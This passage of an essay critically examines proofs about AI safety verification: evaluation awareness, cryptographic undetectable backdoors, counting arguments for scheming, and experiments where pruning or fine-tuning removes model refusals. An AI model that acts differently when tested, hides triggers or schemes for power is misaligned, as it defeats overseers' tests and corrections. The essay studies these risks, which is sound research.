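
Yao makes a related argument about training data, which he calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task. Yao argues that teaching a safety rule by example would require examples from every context, and that producing those would require the complete list of rules that developers lack. This is a good reason not to treat examples as a guarantee, but a safety rule can be much simpler than the task it applies to. The gripper's force limit can be written in one line even though nobody can write down how to grasp every object, and the neuron that caps the force enforces that limit without any examples.

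A tester can look for a date trigger by giving the model a false date, but this fails if the model can tell that it is in a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this problem. In its framework, a policy depends on the interaction history and on a signal z, which stands for anything that helps the system distinguish evaluation from ordinary use. Two hypotheses about a system are equivalent under an evaluation if they give the same probability to every possible result. The theorem is that, when policies can depend on z and the class of policies is rich enough, passing a finite evaluation narrows the possibilities only to a set of equivalent hypotheses, some of which may predict different behavior outside the evaluation.

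Suppose the signal is a sensor reading z, which is 0 in the laboratory and 1 in the factory, and the gripper's force is |x| + 2z. An engineer could test every x from −1 to 1 in the laboratory and never see a force above 1, but in the factory the force is never below 2. The laboratory tests miss the fault because it depends on z, which they never vary.

Santos-Grueiro counts any statistical link between z and the evaluation as "evaluation awareness", but a weak link isn't enough to hide this fault. If the sensor gives a false reading of 1 on 1% of laboratory runs, 500 runs will reveal the fault with probability above 99%. To stay hidden, the harmful behaviour has to depend on a signal that almost never appears in testing. Testers can therefore improve their chances of finding it by making tests more like deployment or by checking a random sample of real use.

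Santos-Grueiro's definition of verifiability is also stricter than safety requires, because under it the test results must rule out every hypothesis but one. Two policies that apply forces of 0.55 and 0.56 at an untested input are different hypotheses, but both are safe. A certifier only needs to know that every hypothesis consistent with the results is safe. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find violations and measure compliance within the tested range, but argues that ruling out the other hypotheses requires information beyond inputs and outputs.

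### Yao's diagonal argument

Unlike tests, which observe a policy, alignment techniques change it. Yao treats a technique as an algorithm Aᵢ that takes a policy π and returns a modified policy Aᵢ(π). His coverage claim is that for any list of techniques A₁, A₂, A₃, …, there is a policy π* for which every Aᵢ(π*) still acts unsafely on some input.

His proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Flip the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on. The flipped digits form a sequence that differs from every sequence on the list. In Yao's version, a policy outputs 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe), and each input is a pair (i, y), made up of a technique's number and some data. Given (i, y), the policy π* carries out three steps:

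1. Apply Aᵢ to π_safe, a policy that always outputs 0.
2. Run the resulting policy on y and call its output o.
3. Output 1 − o.

On inputs with the number i, π* does the opposite of what Aᵢ classifies as safe. Yao concludes that Aᵢ(π*) must be unsafe on those inputs, but three simple techniques show that this doesn't follow.

| Technique | Output after applying it to π_safe | Output of π* on inputs with the technique's number | Output there after applying the technique to π* | Unsafe, as claimed? |
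|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁: change nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A₂: always output 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| A₃: swap 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

A₂ replaces every policy with one that always refuses. This makes π* safe on every input, so the theorem is false for any list that includes A₂.

The error comes from the first step. The policy π* contradicts Aᵢ(π_safe), but the theorem is about Aᵢ(π*), which can be completely different. In Cantor's argument, the sequences on the list stay fixed while he builds the new one, whereas here the technique acts on π* after Yao has built it.

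Making π* refer to itself doesn't help. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own code, so π* could apply Aᵢ to itself and output the opposite of what Aᵢ(π*) outputs. With A₂, π* would output 1 where A₂(π*) outputs 0. That proves only that A₂ changed the policy, as an alignment technique is supposed to do. With A₁, π* would call itself forever and never produce an output.

### Requiring the result to be useful

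People don't usually count refusing everything as alignment, so an obvious repair is to require the modified policy to be useful, for example by performing a certain task. The theorem still fails if even one safe policy performs that task, because a technique can discard whatever policy it receives and return the safe one.

A stricter requirement is that the technique replace only the original policy's unacceptable outputs. If a program can determine whether an output is acceptable, the output filter that Melo and colleagues suggest meets this requirement for every policy, so a single technique still aligns them all.

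The claim becomes true when no program can make the judgement. Suppose an assistant starts programs that users submit, and nobody can interrupt a program once it has started. Starting a program is acceptable only if it will never perform some forbidden operation. To meet the stricter requirement, a technique would have to make the assistant always reach a decision, start every safe program and refuse every unsafe one. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can do that. Every technique that an algorithm can carry out therefore fails on this one assistant, and the proof needs no diagonal construction.

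This is the strongest version of Yao's claim that holds up, but a technique can fail the requirement merely by refusing some safe programs, even if it never starts an unsafe one.

### The finite-rulebook theorem

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper with the same task as this assistant. His theorem that no rulebook can approve every safe program and no unsafe one depends on four assumptions:

- Programs are deterministic, can simulate any other program and can refer to their own code. They have no limit on time or memory.
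- The rule is fixed and depends only on what an observer sees a program do, such as performing a forbidden operation, publishing a value or returning an answer. The observer doesn't see timing.
- Every approval comes with a finite certificate that a checking program can verify in finite time. Certificates and rulebooks can be of any length.
- The gatekeeper judges the original program. It can read and run the program for as long as it likes, but cannot modify it.

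He applies the theorem to three rules and asks separately whether certificates can cover all violations and all compliant programs.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same values whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

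A violation involving the forbidden operation can be certified by the number of steps after which the operation happens. A leaked secret is harder to certify. For example, a program might publish 0 if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, first simulate another program P and publish 0 only if P stops. The output reveals the secret exactly when P never stops, so a system that certified every leak would also certify every program that never stops, which no system with checkable certificates can do.

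Similar reasoning applies to the requirement that a system answer every request. A program can handle request number n by simulating P for n steps, then answering if P is still running or looping forever if P has stopped. This program answers every request if and only if P never stops.

Even a short, simple program can be hard to certify as safe. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have failed to settle since 1742. In his tests, it behaved safely for a million steps.

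Pérez-Acle also gives a diagonal argument that works. For any sound rulebook, he builds a program q that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified q, then q would be unsafe, which contradicts soundness. So the rulebook never certifies q, and q is safe because its search never ends. This argument succeeds where Yao's fails because a sound rulebook must give a true verdict on q as written, while a technique may replace the program. To build q, he adds code to the rulebook's checking program. For four small checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the added code came to between 938 and 949 characters.

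The argument extends to any infinite list of sound rulebooks that an algorithm can print, but not to every countable list. Yao makes the broader claim for techniques. The rulebooks on a printable list can be combined into a single rulebook whose certificates state which original rulebook to consult. The combined rulebook is sound, so it fails to approve some safe program q, and therefore every rulebook on the list also fails to approve q. The list of all sound rulebooks is countable too, but for each safe program it includes a rulebook that approves only that program, so every safe program is approved by at least one rulebook on the list. No algorithm can print this list, because that would require identifying every safe program.

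A gatekeeper can avoid the problem if it doesn't have to approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet its obligations if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, operating systems that use eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the system's core, admit only programs they can prove safe, so they reject some safe ones. Asking only what a program does within a time limit also makes the question decidable. But for some programs, a checker that is always right about what happens within the limit must take roughly as long as running them would.

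*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broader claim that any guardrail will miss some harmful prompts. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, checkable system of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. In his proof, the unprovable truth is that every program that outputs a certain harmful prompt is longer than n bits. But a guardrail can block that prompt without proving this. For example, a guardrail that blocks everything stops every harmful prompt, whatever truths it leaves unproved. His version for finite context windows has a further gap. In one of its two cases, the statement that is supposed to be true but unprovable is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as confirming the theorem.

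### Hidden triggers

Yao gives another argument that no technique can make every system easy to verify, using a policy in which cryptography hides the trigger for catastrophic behaviour. The policy applies a pseudorandom function with a secret key to each input, then acts catastrophically if the first bit of the result is 1 and safely otherwise. Yao argues that removing this behaviour, or even detecting it, would require breaking the cryptography.

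But the first bit is 1 for about half of all inputs, so ten random tests reveal at least one catastrophe with probability 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9%. A tester without the key can't predict which inputs are dangerous but can easily find one by trying a few.

Removing the trigger is also simple, because a technique can make the policy output "safe" every time. Yao rules this out by requiring techniques to preserve most of the policy's circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute it. But his policy has only two possible outputs, so the only safe alternative is to give the same output every time, which takes almost no gates. The size requirement therefore excludes the only safe policy, without any need for cryptography.

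An attacker can avoid detection by making the trigger rarer. If a catastrophe requires the first 100 bits all to be 1, about 8 in every 10³¹ inputs cause one, so random tests will practically never find such an input. But the attacker can't find one by trial and error either. A digital signature solves this problem, because only the holder of a private key can produce one, while anyone can check it with a public key.

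Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that a malicious trainer can use digital signatures to plant undetectable backdoors in a model. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, which the attacker can add to any input by changing it slightly. If nobody can forge signatures, no efficient tester who can only query the model will find an input on which the two models differ.

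Someone who reads that model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The same researchers also showed how to hide a backdoor from a person who has all the weights and training data, but their proof covers only simple kinds of network, not transformers. One kind uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly altered distribution. Distinguishing them from weights drawn from the original distribution would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

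An efficient, sound verifier that checks whether small changes to an input can flip a model's output must reject every backdoored network, because the backdoor allows such changes. If it accepted a noticeable share of honest networks from the same training method, its verdicts would distinguish the two kinds, which the proof rules out. It must therefore also reject nearly all the honest networks, including any that are safe. The hardness results for ReLU networks show only that some networks are difficult to certify, whereas this argument applies to typical networks from a particular training method. The argument assumes that the verifier receives only the finished model and the data, but a trainer who takes the random weights from a public source can also show that nobody has altered them.

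A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. In 2024, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa proved this for tasks whose correct answers have certain mathematical structures. For example, suppose the task is to say whether a fixed set of positions in a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and a backdoored model answers correctly for 99% of strings. To find the answer for a string x without trusting the model on x itself:

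1. Draw a random string r of the same length.
2. Flip each bit of x wherever r has a 1, and call the result x′.
3. Run the model on x′ and on r. The answer for x is "odd" if exactly one of the two outputs is "odd".

Taken separately, x′ and r are both completely random strings, so each output is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. This holds even if x contains the attacker's trigger. Repeating the process five times and taking a majority vote reduces the error to below one in 10,000. The neuron that caps the gripper's force also removes a fault without locating it. Both methods require knowing something about correct behaviour in advance, and nobody has shown that "a safe reply to this message" has a structure like the odd-or-even task's.

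### From existence to training

All of these proofs construct an unsafe or uncertifiable system on purpose, and none shows how often training would produce one. Pérez-Acle measured how often the problem arises by chance in 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest he tried, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%. A test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. But when he wrote programs to defeat particular checkers, every checker that stopped before the full time limit gave the wrong verdict.

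Training differs from random sampling, and it can produce systems that behave differently under test. Santos-Grueiro deliberately produced one by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, using only ordinary supervised training with no harmful content. The model complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when they conveyed the same intent implicitly. There is also evidence from models that nobody trained to do this. According to MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that AI systems could recognise tests and behave innocently to pass ones they would otherwise fail. This shows that such behaviour occurs, but not that it is undetectable, since the researchers detected it.

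Developers can also make the problem worse by adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of tests. They are then choosing the policy after the tests, which is the order that lets the spiked gripper pass. They can reverse the order by holding back some tests until training is over and using each only once. This prevents them from fitting the model to those tests, but the model could still recognise that it is being tested.

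## Counting arguments that safe policies are rare

Yao also argues, by counting policies, that safe ones are rare. Under his "combinatorial scarcity" theorem, the share of policies that are perfectly safe is 2^−(2ᵐ), where m stands for how much the system can express. At m = 10, that is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The dispute over such counts is mostly about whether they are evidence about the models that training produces.

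### One safe function in 65,536

A policy that reads m bits and outputs either 0 or 1 assigns one output to each of 2ᵐ possible inputs. Each input can be assigned either output, so there are 2^(2ᵐ) different policies. With 4 bits, there are 16 inputs and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies. If 0 is always safe and 1 never is, only 1 of those 65,536 policies is safe, the one that always outputs 0.

As in his coNP proof, Yao assumes only that the system can handle any m inputs, but then counts all 2ᵐ inputs of m bits. At m = 4, four inputs allow only 2⁴ = 16 policies, so the share of safe policies would be 1 in 16. At m = 10, it would be 1 in 1,024 instead of 10⁻³⁰⁸.

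If m means bits, the arithmetic is right, but the argument works only if the network can compute every function of m bits. A network with N bits of weights has at most 2ᴺ settings, so it can compute at most 2ᴺ policies. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is enough for every function only up to m = 43, or about five characters of text. For longer inputs, nearly all the functions in Yao's count are impossible for the network to compute, and the count doesn't give the share of safe policies among the rest.

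Yao also assumes that exactly one function is safe, which makes the share of safe functions as small as it can be without being zero. Often an action is dangerous only in some situations. Suppose output 1 opens a valve, which is dangerous for only 2 of the 16 inputs. A safe policy must output 0 on those two inputs and can output either value on the other 14, so 2¹⁴ of the 2¹⁶ possible policies are safe, or one in four.

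| What the policy reads | Inputs where output 1 is unsafe | All policies | Safe policies | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4 inputs | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 bits | 16 | 65,536 | 1 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 4 bits | 2 | 65,536 | 16,384 | 1 in 4 |

Safe policies become rare again when there are many inputs on which something can go wrong. Suppose a policy chooses among 1,000 actions on each of a million inputs, and exactly one action is unsafe for each input. The share of policies that never choose an unsafe action is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. Allowing up to 100 unsafe choices raises the share only to about 10⁻²⁹². Safe policies can therefore be rare even when more than one function is safe, but this result still depends on Yao's other assumption, that all functions count equally.

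### Correct spelling is rarer still

Almost any skill is rare under a uniform measure, which counts all functions equally. There are about 11.9 million strings of five letters, and roughly one in 1,000 is an English word. Among policies that output a five-letter string on each of a million inputs, the share that always output a word is about 10 to the power −3,000,000. Requiring a word only 99% of the time still leaves a share below 10 to the power −2,900,000. By this count, good spelling is far rarer than safety in the example with 1,000 actions, yet language models spell almost every word correctly.

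In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument that safe policies are rare to a creationist argument about proteins. With 20 kinds of amino acid possible at each position, a protein 100 amino acids long has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and very few of them do anything useful. Creationists conclude that chance could not have found the useful ones. But evolution keeps sequences that work and varies them, rather than drawing each one independently, and training is also a directed search.

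A uniform measure over functions would make learning impossible. Suppose a learner has seen the correct outputs for 15 of the 16 four-bit inputs, and all were 0. Two functions still fit, one that outputs 0 on the last input and one that outputs 1, and under a uniform measure they are equally likely. The learner can infer nothing about the outputs it hasn't seen, however many it has seen. Any method that generalises to new inputs must favour some functions over others before it sees the data.

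Safety is still harder to learn than spelling, because nearly every sentence of training text gives the model evidence about spelling, while a dangerous situation may never come up. Yao's separate theorem on rare disasters states that the number of real-world samples needed grows as one divided by the disaster's probability. A 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once requires about three million samples. Developers can construct examples instead of waiting for them, but only of disasters they have thought of.

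### Zero prior probability and nearly zero

Yao also uses PAC-Bayes theory, a statistical framework for bounding how often a learned policy can fail, to argue that no finite amount of data makes up for the rarity of safe policies. The theory starts from a prior P, a probability distribution over policies that is fixed before seeing any data. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior Q, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q puts all its probability on the set S of safe policies, this divergence is at least log₂(1/P(S)) bits, so the minimum divergence grows as safe policies become rarer under the prior.

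His proof has four steps:

1. Assume that the prior gives safe policies a probability of exactly zero.
2. Assume that every other policy fails at a rate of at least some positive number, ε_min.
3. With finite data, the divergence must be finite, so Q must also give safe policies probability zero.
4. The average failure rate after training is therefore at least ε_min.

Step 3 is correct for Bayesian updating, which multiplies each policy's prior probability by how well the policy fits the data, so a policy that starts at zero stays at zero. But the PAC-Bayes inequality doesn't require a finite divergence. It sets an upper bound on the failure rate, and the bound rises with the divergence. If the divergence is infinite, so is the bound, which means only that the inequality guarantees nothing. Ordinary training ends at a single point in weight space, and any smooth prior gives that point probability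 zero. For example, the one-weight model described earlier reached w = 1 in a single step, even though that point had prior probability zero.

The theorem would also permit very safe policies. If all 100-bit inputs are equally likely, a policy that fails on only one has a failure rate of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With ε_min at that level, the theorem allows failure rates far below the one in a billion that Yao thinks society will demand.

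Yao justifies step 1 partly with his count of functions, but the count gives a tiny positive number, and here the difference between tiny and zero is enormous. For m = 16, the safe function's share is 2 to the power −65,536. Reaching it costs 65,536 bits, one for each possible input, which is 8 kilobytes. A probability of zero would cost infinitely many. Yao's own simulation is a much milder case. He drew 50,000 linear policies at random and found that 0.372% had a hazard probability below 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of about 8 bits.

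The cost also depends on the prior, and the PAC-Bayes inequality holds for any prior fixed in advance. Take a policy with prior probability p that makes no mistakes on n random examples. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is at most

(ln(1/p) + 3)/n.

Under a uniform prior with m = 16, this method needs about 4.5 million examples to show that the always-safe function fails less than 1% of the time, which is 69 times the number of inputs. A thousand examples are enough if the prior gives that function a probability of 1 in 1,000.

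The probability that a reasonable prior gives to safe behaviour depends on how briefly that behaviour can be described. Yao calls safety "a highly compressible concept" in one passage, but elsewhere claims that safety rules contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store. If the rules really are that long, a reasonable prior could give safe behaviour very little probability. But Yao's proof of the second claim is a sketch that points to the number of laws and cultural taboos without estimating how many bits they take up.

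### Carlsmith's counting argument for scheming

A better-known counting argument concerns a model's goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks how likely training is to produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do this. A model that wanted to fill the world with paper clips, for example, might behave helpfully until nobody could stop it. A model that performs well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well, and other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

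Carlsmith calls this the strict version and puts more trust in a "hazy" one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some account of why training would avoid them. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25%, a figure that doesn't follow from counting alone. The estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has gone through standard training on varied real-world tasks.

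Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In this argument, there are "more" networks that merely memorise their training data than networks that generalise, because memorising networks can do anything on other inputs while generalising networks must compute fairly specific functions. Training should therefore produce a network that memorises.

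Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10 to the power 430,100,828 possible functions. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems still leaves about 10 to the power 430,096,561, and nearly all of those get most of the remaining problems wrong. A counting argument would therefore predict that the trained network fails on new problems, but it generalised to them. Larger networks can represent more of the functions that fail, yet in practice they usually generalise better than smaller ones.

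Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks to fit their training data while rewarding them for errors on other data. These networks were almost perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5%, and its path through weight space passed close to many of the bad networks without ending at one.

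Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments rest on a faulty rule, the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their examples show that an outcome is not more likely just because there are more ways for it to occur, but justifying a figure that low would also require evidence that training disfavours schemers.

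Carlsmith answered roughly as follows. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to give a high probability to his having eaten at a Chinese restaurant. The town also has far more cinemas than golf courses, but learning that Bob went golfing last week doesn't tell us much about where he ate. Carlsmith argued that to draw a conclusion about schemers from the fact that networks don't overfit, one has to name a property that training favours and schemers lack.

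### What to count

The result of a counting argument can depend on how the possibilities are counted. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The question has no definite answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn at random. If you choose the line's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

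One reader objected that the choice of measure hardly matters for AI, because almost any measure of the possibilities gives goals compatible with human survival a tiny share, unless somebody builds those goals in. The author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs again and again. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces harmless goals as reliably. The author still accepts counting as some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the count departs from how developers train models.

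Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made a counting argument of his own, objected that Belrose and Pope counted functions when they should have counted the networks or programs that compute them. This changes the result for addition. Suppose every bit string of some great length is a program, and the computer ignores whatever comes after the working part. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, the remaining bits can be anything, so strings that start with that program make up about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the total. A table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,000 bits, so all the programs that store such a table, whatever they do on other inputs, make up about 2⁻¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorise by roughly 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ to one.

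Counting programs amounts to favouring simple ones. It gives the right answer about overfitting, but it could still favour schemers. After the release of GPT-5, a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that a program can leave its goal unspecified and use whatever random bits fill that space. If the program is a capable enough planner, almost any goal will lead it to behave well during training.

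The disagreement depends on whether the intended goal takes more bits to specify than the extra machinery that scheming requires. Suppose the goal takes 20 bits to write down, and scheming takes d extra bits of machinery for working out when to pretend. Schemers leave the 20 bits free but use up d others, so they outnumber non-schemers by 2^(20 − d) to one. That ratio is 1,024 to one if d is 10, and one to 1,024 if d is 30. Nobody has measured either number of bits in a real network. Carlsmith himself thinks that the extra reasoning schemers must do matters more than the simplicity of their goals. The commenter also accepted that deception takes more computation, and that the argument has little force for systems that aren't yet capable of this kind of planning.

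Belrose and Pope reject the calculation's picture of a planner that could take any goal. Such a planner would have to keep knowledge useful for every possible goal, which is inefficient, so they expect training to produce specialised habits instead. On their view, a "goal" is a convenient description of how a system behaves, and the network has no separate space for random bits to fill. Counting can't settle this disagreement about how capable models will work internally.

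### Which functions random weights produce

The preference for simple functions appears even in a network with one neuron. Suppose the neuron reads two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if ua + vb + c is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. The three weights u, v and c are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. A uniform measure over the 16 functions of two bits gives each one 6.25%, but their shares of weight space are very different from this.

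| Function | Share if all functions count equally | Share under random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 6.25% | 27.7% |
| Always 1 | 6.25% | 27.7% |
| Copy a | 6.25% | 4.8% |
| a and b | 6.25% | 1.5% |
| Exactly one of a and b | 6.25% | 0% |

If 0 is safe and 1 is unsafe, the always-safe and always-unsafe functions are each more than four times as common as Yao's assumption implies. A preference for simplicity makes simple policies common, whether or not they are safe.

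The same tendency has some theoretical support for larger networks. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith reports a claim that random starting weights give simpler functions more probability, as the Levin bound predicts, though he says he hasn't looked into it in depth. Chris Mingard and colleagues ran experiments on the question in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They estimated how likely randomly initialised networks were to compute different functions of several bits, and used those probabilities to predict accurately what trained networks would do. Complex functions are exponentially more numerous than simple ones, but the networks' bias towards simplicity was strong enough to cancel this out. The tasks were small and did not involve goals or deception.

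Belrose and Pope argue that biases of this kind count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer supervised. Such a bias makes functions like the gripper's hidden spike unlikely. But training data can override this tendency, as it did in the small model that Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned to behave differently under evaluation.

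The simplest policy that fits the data can be the wrong one. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described a system trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right rather than seek the coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a couple of percent of training episodes, the problem went away. A vast number of strange policies would also have fitted the new data, but training produced none of them. The researchers could fix the fault with such a small change because they knew they had failed to vary the coin's position.

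## How much weight space around a trained model stays safe

A region of safe weights can have positive volume and still be so small that rounding the weights moves the model out of it. Researchers have therefore tested how far they can move a trained model's weights before its behaviour changes. In some experiments, models still refused harmful requests after sizeable random changes to their weights, but in others, a little extra training stopped them from refusing.

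### Random changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights: LLaMA2-7B-chat and LLaMA3-8B-instruct, both from Meta, version 0.2 of Mistral's instruct model, and Vicuna 1.5, which is built on LLaMA2. They took three steps with each one:

1. Draw a random direction in weight space and scale it, layer by layer, to the norm of that layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).
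2. Add α times that direction to the weights, for values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. At α = 0.1, each layer moves by 10% of its norm.
3. Give the changed model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and record the share that it doesn't refuse, called the attack success rate.

Near α = 0, each model refused about as often as the original. Further out, the attack success rate rose almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a "safety basin". LLaMA2's scores on maths, history and foreign policy questions changed more gradually. The 13-billion-weight version had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

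For any fixed list of prompts, some region like this almost has to exist. If a model always picks its most likely next token and there are no ties, a small enough change to the weights leaves every answer unchanged. The experiment adds that the basins are wide enough to see on a grid with steps of 5% of each layer's norm. But they aren't symmetrical. Along one direction, LLaMA2-7B-chat still refused a request about computer viruses at α = 0.25 but complied in fluent English at α = −0.25.

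Peng and colleagues summarise each basin with a score called VISAGE, which is 100 minus the attack success rate, averaged over random directions. LLaMA3 scored highest, at 90.4, and Vicuna lowest, at 77.4. The score measures a basin's depth, not its volume. As written, the formula excludes points where every attack succeeds, so a model that was safe in a tiny region and completely unsafe everywhere else would score 100.

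The refusal test looks for key phrases such as apologies, so it can err in both directions. At α = 0.5 and α = −0.5, LLaMA2 produced nonsense, which the test counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. Some of the "unsafe" region therefore consists of broken models. This doesn't explain the whole effect, since LLaMA2 remained fluent up to an α of about 0.4, and a separate classifier, LLaMAGuard 2, also found a basin.

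A more serious problem is that even the model at the centre of the basin isn't safe on every input. When Peng and colleagues tried six known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) on the unchanged LLaMA2, four worked. Some small random changes to the weights made these jailbreaks fail. The basin is therefore a region where models refuse plainly worded harmful requests. The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Removing the default system prompt cut the score of an older Mistral model from 74.1 to 20.8.

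Later papers have adopted the basin idea more often than they have tested it. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines a basin as a patch of the plane through the model along two random directions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines it as a connected region of the full weight space and samples 100 random directions, where Peng and colleagues settled on three, but it takes the picture of a safe region with sharp edges from their paper. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports scores for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct after four kinds of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data). The best was 56.1, well below the figures for the original four models, though the differences in models and training make a direct comparison unreliable.

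*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the work by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and using the Clopper-Pearson method to put confidence limits on the proportion of noisy copies that would pass a test. For example, if 100 noisy copies of a model all pass, we can be 95% confident that at least 97% of such copies would. The method does not show where the failing copies lie.

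### Changes made by training

Fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's refusals. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on 10 harmful examples, its attack success rate on the 80 requests rose from about zero to 90%. With 100 harmful examples the rate reached 100%, but adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to those kept it close to zero. The mix of training data determined whether the model left the basin. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside the basin, which is true by definition if the basin is the region where models are safe.

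Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could also weaken a model's refusals. *LoX* (2025) maps the attack success rate of a LLaMA-2-7B model, aligned with 65,600 examples, on a plane through the model's position in weight space. One axis is a direction associated with safety training, and the other is the average direction of fine-tuning on harmless data, either general instructions or school maths problems. The aligned model sits in a "narrow valley" on this map, and benign fine-tuning can move it out. Pushing the weights further along the safety direction before fine-tuning moved the model to a flatter area, where the same fine-tuning did less damage.

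Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the 7- and 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 chat models, comparing the weights that matter most for refusing harmful requests with those that matter most for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but not much for ordinary tasks. Disabling them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed largely the same.

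This shows that refusals depend on relatively few weights, but not that unsafe weights are close by. Three per cent of 7 billion is about 200 million weights. If they are of average size, setting them all to zero moves the model by √0.03, or about 17%, of its norm, which is a large change. The 3% figure also depends on how one scores importance. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier scoring methods assume every weight varies by the same amount or in proportion to its size, although the spread of weights differs between layers.

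Wei and colleagues also froze the critical weights during fine-tuning, but this protected the models only against small amounts of fine-tuning, perhaps because fine-tuning created new pathways around the frozen weights. SafeNeuron, a method from 2026, is designed to spread safety over more neurons so that no small group is critical. This should make it harder to disable refusals by removing neurons, but the freezing result is a reason to doubt that it would also keep retraining from disabling them.

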